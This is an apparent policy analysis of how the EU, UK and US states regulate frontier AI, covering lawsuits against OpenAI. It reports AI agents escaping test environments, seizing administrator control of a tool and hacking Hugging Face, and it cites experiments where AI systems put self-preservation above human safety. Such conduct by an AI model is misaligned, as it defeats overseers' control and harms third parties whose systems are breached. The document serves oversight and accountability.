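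A better reply is that developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, which the Commission said in guidelines published in 2025 begins with the main training run. Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the offence would be taking poor precautions, as shown by the hack. But guidelines can't override the Act, and a court might decide that the exemption takes precedence.

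The third reply depends on the facts. If an escaped model was already on sale in Europe, or was a slightly altered version of one that was, it would be hard to argue that it was still just research.

Timing may cause another problem. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, before the Commission could impose fines, although the duties had applied for almost a year. Lawyers could dispute whether the Commission may punish earlier conduct. Its case would be stronger if it found that a company's precautions were still inadequate after 2 August.

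The Code asks for demanding tests, but companies may test less if they expect a fine whenever a test goes badly. A company can test whether a model is able to hack a system without giving the model access to anyone else's systems, so a regulator could penalise weak containment without penalising the discovery of a dangerous ability.

If the companies' lawyers are right, Europe's law doesn't cover the stage at which some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened. The EU would then have to amend the Act or wait until such a model went on sale.

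### Britain from Bletchley to no bill

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted the Seoul summit six months later. It also set up the world's first state institute for testing advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute.

Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the promise in its first King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. But it never introduced such a bill, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make some regulations on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content. As of October 2026, they hadn't used that power.

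Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, gave the AI minister a place in the cabinet but abolished the technology department. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers admitted in September that parts of the department still had nowhere to go.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has given mixed signals about a law. After the Hugging Face hack, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask him whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what companies had to report after such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In a letter to another committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

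Within about two weeks the minister told the Labour conference that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said the minister was "overstating the position" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A developer that copies material without permission could be sued by the owners, but training itself isn't banned. Copyright law also does very little about AI risk, since a company can train its model abroad and sell it in Britain.

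### What the campaigns obtained

ControlAI, a London-based nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, focused on persuading politicians one at a time. It briefed members of both houses of Parliament and asked them to sign a statement urging the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had signed, including the former defence secretary Des Browne.

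PauseAI has relied more on public protest. In June 2025 its supporters held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside the company's London offices, accusing it of breaking its promises. Two months later, PauseAI organised the parliamentarians' letter to the company.

Parliament did pay more attention. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated the risks of advanced AI, and one peer described experiments in which AI systems put their own preservation above human safety (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). That peer cited another campaign, AI Red Lines, so the attention was not due to ControlAI and PauseAI alone. In June the Conservative peer Lord Holmes asked the government to assess the case for an AI bill covering every sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

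Neither campaign led to a law or even a published draft of one. Over 100 signatures is impressive for a small nonprofit, but signing a statement commits a politician to very little, and most of Parliament's roughly 1,500 members didn't sign.

Supporters of AI legislation disagree about its priorities. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on harms that are already happening, such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect minorities. The committee also objects that powerful developers can pass their legal liability on to the businesses that use their models. The same disagreement over priorities divided people during the drafting of the EU's Code. A single bill could cover both current and future harms,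 but it would be longer and give opponents more to attack.

### The ten gaps in "Guardrails for growth"

On 18 November 2026 another committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made a more detailed case for a law on frontier models. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The EU already addresses most of them in some way.

| Gap in Britain | Nearest EU rule |
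|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | Companies set their own limits under the Code |
| No legal right of access to models | The Commission can demand access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | The Code normally requires outside evaluators |
| Too few controls on training, containment and internal use | The Code has some, but the research exemption may limit them |
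| No safety evidence required before release | A report to the AI Office, usually by the day of release |
| No compulsory incident reports | Reports within two to 15 days under the Code |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it |
| Too few safeguards for irreversible releases | No special rule, but open models with systemic risk have the same safety duties |
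| Weak liability and redress | New product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, cover software |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | EU law protects people who report breaches of the Act |

The committee praises the AI Security Institute but points out that it isn't a regulator. It finds that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

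The government's account supports the first of these. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in October, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that ministers had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. They succeeded, and the institute was testing one of Google's Gemini 4 models. But Britain presumably wouldn't have needed weeks of diplomacy if it had a secure right to test these models. The third problem may be the most serious, because no AI law would let ministers stop a company from releasing a model that the institute had found dangerous.

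Much of the evidence in the House of Commons inquiry into AI security risks came from people who had worked inside the companies. The inquiry began on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of those two companies, Google DeepMind and Meta had to respond to them immediately afterwards, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee cites answers from early in its hearings to support its claim that frontier AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks.

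It also cites an April session with two academic computer scientists, Neil Lawrence and Dame Wendy Hall, when it argues that Britain could become a leading exporter of services that test and certify AI (session recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). But the scorecards don't seem to have been central to the committee's argument, which puts more emphasis on incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems.

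The report makes recommendations on each gap and suggests that Britain may need five approaches at once:

1. specific laws against known risks;
2. a general legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
3. digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a system violates;
4. criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
5. an international convention on AI safety, which the committee hopes to see in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20.

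The general duty would differ most from the American state laws, because it would apply even to dangers that a company's framework never mentioned. Its disadvantage is that nobody can say in advance exactly what it would require, so its effect would depend heavily on the regulator and the courts.

The committee also makes an economic argument. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to Britain's output, and argues that this won't happen unless people trust the technology. Regulation may well increase trust, but the estimates don't show how much of the gain depends on having a law.

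### What ministers have said since

The government had not formally replied to the committee by 7 December. On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that nations must urgently agree on the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He has also promised to use the G20 presidency to develop a global code, which would address the fifth of the committee's approaches but not the four domestic ones.

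A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea of a British AI law. He told the BBC that such a law was "not something any one country could pass" and might cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026).

Reynolds's worry is reasonable for the most demanding proposals. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, and most leading developers are American or Chinese. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. If Britain insisted on testing every model and could block releases, a company might launch elsewhere first. The institute might then lose the early access that ministers had just worked to keep.

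The worry that companies would give up the British market is much less convincing for rules on incident reports, whistleblower protection and published frameworks. The largest developers already have to provide versions of these in California or the EU, and a British law that accepted the same documents would add little work.

Ministers may take a smaller step first. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October, protects essential services such as hospitals and water companies. Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen it, for instance through the reporting of near misses involving AI. That could help Britain learn about incidents sooner. But given the bill's focus, as he described it, the government might learn that an AI agent had got into a hospital's systems without the bill putting any duty on the company that built the agent.

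## Can companies now be held to their word?

At least ten US states are suing OpenAI over safety, and California can fine a large developer that ignores its own safety framework. But no court appears to have decided yet whether an AI company broke a safety promise. The new state laws make breaking a strong promise riskier than writing a weak one, so a company can avoid much of the risk by promising less.

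### When a broken promise is deception

To treat a broken promise as deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead people acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or use. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

In 2014, for example, the FTC accused Snapchat of deception because recipients could easily keep messages that the company had said would disappear forever. Anyone could check that claim, but most safety promises are much harder to test. If the fictional Northlake says that it "takes safety extremely seriously", lawyers would call this puffery, a boast too vague to prove false. But Northlake would be misstating a fact if it said that outside experts had attacked its filters for two weeks when they had stopped after one.

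A promise about the future is harder to sue over, because a company can honestly change its mind. Anthropic made a promise to pause, then openly dropped it before having to act on it. To call that promise deceptive, the FTC would probably need evidence that Anthropic never meant to keep it, and none has appeared. OpenAI's announcement that it was dedicating 20% of its computing power to one team was more specific, but a lawyer would struggle to show that anyone bought a ChatGPT subscription because of it.

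The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek penalties if the company disobeys. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. A first FTC case against an AI company might therefore produce only another promise, though a legally binding one. In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

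States have their own versions of this law, and some are tougher. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices, and the *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* confirms that the law covers AI. The state can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading message separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. By comparison, SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

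### Misleading investors

Investors may care more than customers about a company's safety practices. US securities law prohibits materially false statements to people buying or selling shares, including shares in private companies. Investors who sue for fraud usually have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors. After a fatal 737 MAX crash, the company allegedly vouched for the plane's safety even though it knew of a problem with the flight-control software. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the charges. An AI company could face a similar case if it told investors that its test environments were secure while its engineers were reporting escapes.

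General assurances carry less legal risk for the company. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors in Cigna, a health insurer that had said it had policies for complying with Medicare rules. The judges thought such statements were too generic for investors to rely on. Much of a typical safety framework is closer to Cigna's statements than to Boeing's. Nobody appears to have brought a securities case over a safety framework yet.

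### The states against OpenAI

State attorneys general have moved faster. Kentucky's 2026 suit over Character.AI was the first by a state against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

On 1 June Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe even as it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. In September Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Such an order would impose something close to the outside checks that California's legislature removed from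 SB 53.

Eight more states filed coordinated suits in October, alleging that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, reliable and appropriate for teenagers. *Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026) lists the states as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model.

These suits mainly concern what OpenAI told consumers about a product. California's suit, filed on 16 November, comes closer to the promises that evaluators have been checking. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that, in the weeks before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the company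 broke its own internal policies and missed signs that the agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

Bonta also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the public. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

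OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. That is a weak defense against the deception claim, because a company can mislead people about a problem its rivals share. It is a stronger defense against the nuisance claim, which depends partly on whether OpenAI behaved unreasonably.

California had separate leverage over OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta was one of the officials who approved the company's restructuring in 2025, and in return he obtained a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites POLITICO. A regulator can demand binding promises without a new statute if a company needs its approval for something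 else, but most AI companies won't often need such approval.

### The first allegation under SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Within six weeks, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI blamed the model's missing safeguards on ambiguous wording.

Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that these safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argued that the model's "High" rating for hacking required them, and found no sign of them at release. If the group's reading of the framework is right, OpenAI broke both its promise and the law.

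OpenAI said the model didn't need them because it hadn't shown, in indirect tests, that it could work independently for long periods. The company said its Safety Advisory Group agreed. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't be sure, because an earlier, weaker model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

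OpenAI could also argue in its defence that it was being cautious. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold, but treated it as High anyway. A court might hesitate to punish that caution. Doing so would also give other companies a reason to withhold a rating until they were certain.

Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks, so vague wording may protect companies unless judges adopt one, in which case it would become a risk for them. The law's good-faith exemption covers false statements about a framework but not a failure to follow it, so OpenAI could in principle be liable even if it honestly misread its own rules.

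The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action on the allegation appears to have followed. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face hack, some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use.

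The Midas Project couldn't sue, because only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. Employees whom the law protects can sue over retaliation, but not over a company's failure to follow its framework. A private plaintiff who had lost money might try to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful" practices in general, but nobody appears to have tested this with SB 53.

### What SB 53 missed

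The state said the Hugging Face hack didn't meet the reporting threshold in its new law, SB 53, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control over a model as reportable only if it causes death or injury. But it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, so other readings may be possible. Mission Local reports that the law didn't cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

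The duty to follow a framework applies even when an incident falls below the reporting threshold. If OpenAI's framework promised safeguards for internal use and the company left them out, it could have broken SB 53 even though nobody got hurt. But the first page of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case as an "unlawful" practice, but the state evidently chose to lead with older and broader laws.

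### A nonprofit's lawsuit over the hack

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, had sued OpenAI in San Francisco seven weeks earlier, on 29 September. The suit relies on California's computer crime law, which prohibits "knowingly" accessing someone's systems without permission. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* quotes LASST as saying that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law".

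Under a new section of California's Civil Code, in force since January, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". LASST cites this section against the obvious defence that the agents did it on their own, but it still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly.

LASST's timeline, which Bot Mutiny summarises, seems designed to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST alleges that agents had found a way onto the internet by 26 May through a tool called Artifactory, and took administrator control of it a month later. OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed its tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began on 10 July and involved about 700 agents. LASST's case is much stronger if OpenAI knew about the escape when it restarted the tests. If the company thought it had fixed the problem, it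 may have been careless without knowingly hacking anyone.

LASST also has to show that it has a right to sue, because OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by spending staff time responding to a threat to its existing mission, as long as that work is separate from preparing a lawsuit. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the hack. This might be harder in federal court. In 2025 a federal judge in Hawaii ruled that an AI safety advocate lacked standing to sue OpenAI over alleged harms to the state, according to a summary by Midpage (2025).

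LASST is asking the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's systems without permission, including through its agents. It is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", and there is no public sign of a ruling yet. A victory wouldn't hold OpenAI to a promise, because hacking is illegal whatever a company has promised. But it would show that a nonprofit with no power under SB 53 can sometimes use a general law instead.

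### Do binding rules fix what evaluators found?

Evaluators complained that companies write their own thresholds, can revise them, control most of the evidence and would choose their own auditors. The laws and the main federal bill deal with these problems very unevenly.

| Problem | California and New York | Illinois | European Union | FRONTIER Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies write their own thresholds | They still do | They still do | They do, but the AI Office can challenge them | The government sets minimum requirements |
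| Companies can revise them | Yes, with published reasons | Yes, with published reasons | Yes, but the AI Office sees the new text | Yes, but not below the minimum |
| Companies control the evidence | They must publish summaries | Auditors also get access | The Commission can demand documents and access | Auditors, verifiers and the government get access |
| Companies choose their auditors | No audit required | Yes | Yes, for outside evaluators | Yes, but the largest must also use a licensed verifier |

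State law affects thresholds the least. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that SB 53 requires a company to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A large developer can no longer leave thresholds out, as Cohere and Naver did, but it can set them as high as it likes.

The rules on revision prohibit a company from quietly editing its framework, but allow it to weaken its commitments openly, as Anthropic did. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI used a safety report to explain what it had meant by its framework, rather than amending the framework before the release. If companies can reinterpret their frameworks this way, the duty to justify changes loses much of its value.

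The biggest improvement is in access to evidence. California served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, and the company has since admitted to Attorney General Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number nobody compiling a scorecard could have found. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and handing over mostly public material, with redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he is right, even a state with a subpoena may have to go to court to get the information an evaluator would want.

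Staff could supply some of the missing evidence, but SB 53 mainly protects employees in critical safety roles. San Francisco Public Press points out that this excludes freelancers, temporary workers and thousands of junior and mid-level staff. A contractor who noticed an AI agent escaping might therefore have much less protection than a manager.

**Auditors** are the hardest to fix while companies choose and pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, large factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors under the usual system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was well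 above it. Those under the new system were about 80% less likely to wrongly pass a factory, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether an AI safeguard works. The experiment still supports the Brennan Center's proposal for a common fund to pay for audits of AI companies. None of the laws in the table uses such a fund. Illinois lets each company hire and pay its own auditor. California's planned register will keep out unregistered auditors, but registered ones could still compete for clients by being lenient. The FRONTIER Act's threat to withdraw a verifier's licence would help more, although the company would still be the verifier's customer.

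### Does liability make companies promise less?

SB 53 punishes Northlake for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the company to promise one week of attacks on its filters and run a second if there's time. This would make the public document weaker without necessarily making the model less safe. But Northlake could later drop the second week without telling anyone.

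American privacy law created a similar incentive. Long before most states required privacy policies to contain much, the FTC could sue companies for breaking them, so companies had good reason to write broad policies that were hard to break.

The clearest sign of this among AI companies is the thin document that Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53. The Midas Project, by contrast, could cite OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, when it accused the company of breaking California law. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to keep their more ambitious promises out of the document that the state can enforce, though laws against deception would still apply to those promises.

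Fear of liability doesn't explain most of the earlier retreats. Before California passed SB 53, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all written clauses that let them do less if their competitors did less. European duties were approaching, so the timing alone can't rule out legal worries, but the content of the clauses is better evidence. A company worried about lawsuits would soften its firm wording everywhere, not just for cases where competitors do less. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite also promised more detailed risk reports, which give critics and prosecutors more material.

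Legal pressure can also make companies do more. Bloomberg Government found that some companies with chatbots had begun to change their policies and practices to prepare for investigations. After the Hugging Face hack, while investigations were under way, OpenAI published technical reports and created a framework for identifying when its agents act against its instructions. Embarrassment or customers' worries could also explain OpenAI's actions.

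The risk that companies will promise less seems greatest where the law punishes broken promises but sets no minimum standard. A minimum would stop companies from promising almost nothing, but they could still avoid promising more than it requires. Legislators could reduce that problem by letting companies label some goals as experimental and penalising them only for lying about their progress on those goals.

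### Too weak or too heavy?

Critics of SB 53 say the law fell short in the first big test of the issue it covers. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047, told Mission Local that Governor Newsom had been wrong to prefer SB 53. Newsom's spokesperson told the outlet in response that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

SB 1047 might not have prevented the hack. An outside auditor required by the bill might have noticed that agents were getting out in May, but OpenAI could also have passed an audit in the spring and made its mistakes in July.

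The opposite complaint is that companies now face too much law, much of it unpredictable. OpenAI faces suits from at least ten states under different statutes, a nonprofit's suit and a possible federal case, and some of the plaintiffs want courts to redesign how it tests its models. Judges have little expertise in model testing, and public nuisance is so flexible that a company can't easily tell in advance what it forbids. Even if one company's misconduct justifies a lawsuit, a series of lawsuits is a poor way to set technical standards for an industry.

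The two complaints are compatible. The AI statutes are narrow and carry small penalties, which is one reason prosecutors turn to older, broader laws that can carry much larger ones. Companies that dislike those suits have reason to support a more demanding statute if it clearly defines what counts as adequate. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both support a federal bill that hasn't passed.

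Heavy liability could also discourage honesty about accidents. LASST built much of its case on OpenAI's own technical report and on an independent report by METR, published the same day. A company that expects its next report to be used as evidence against it may publish less. Aviation has partly solved this problem by usually sparing American pilots a penalty if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, though not if they caused an accident or committed a crime. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, but it doesn't offer companies similar protection for reporting promptly.
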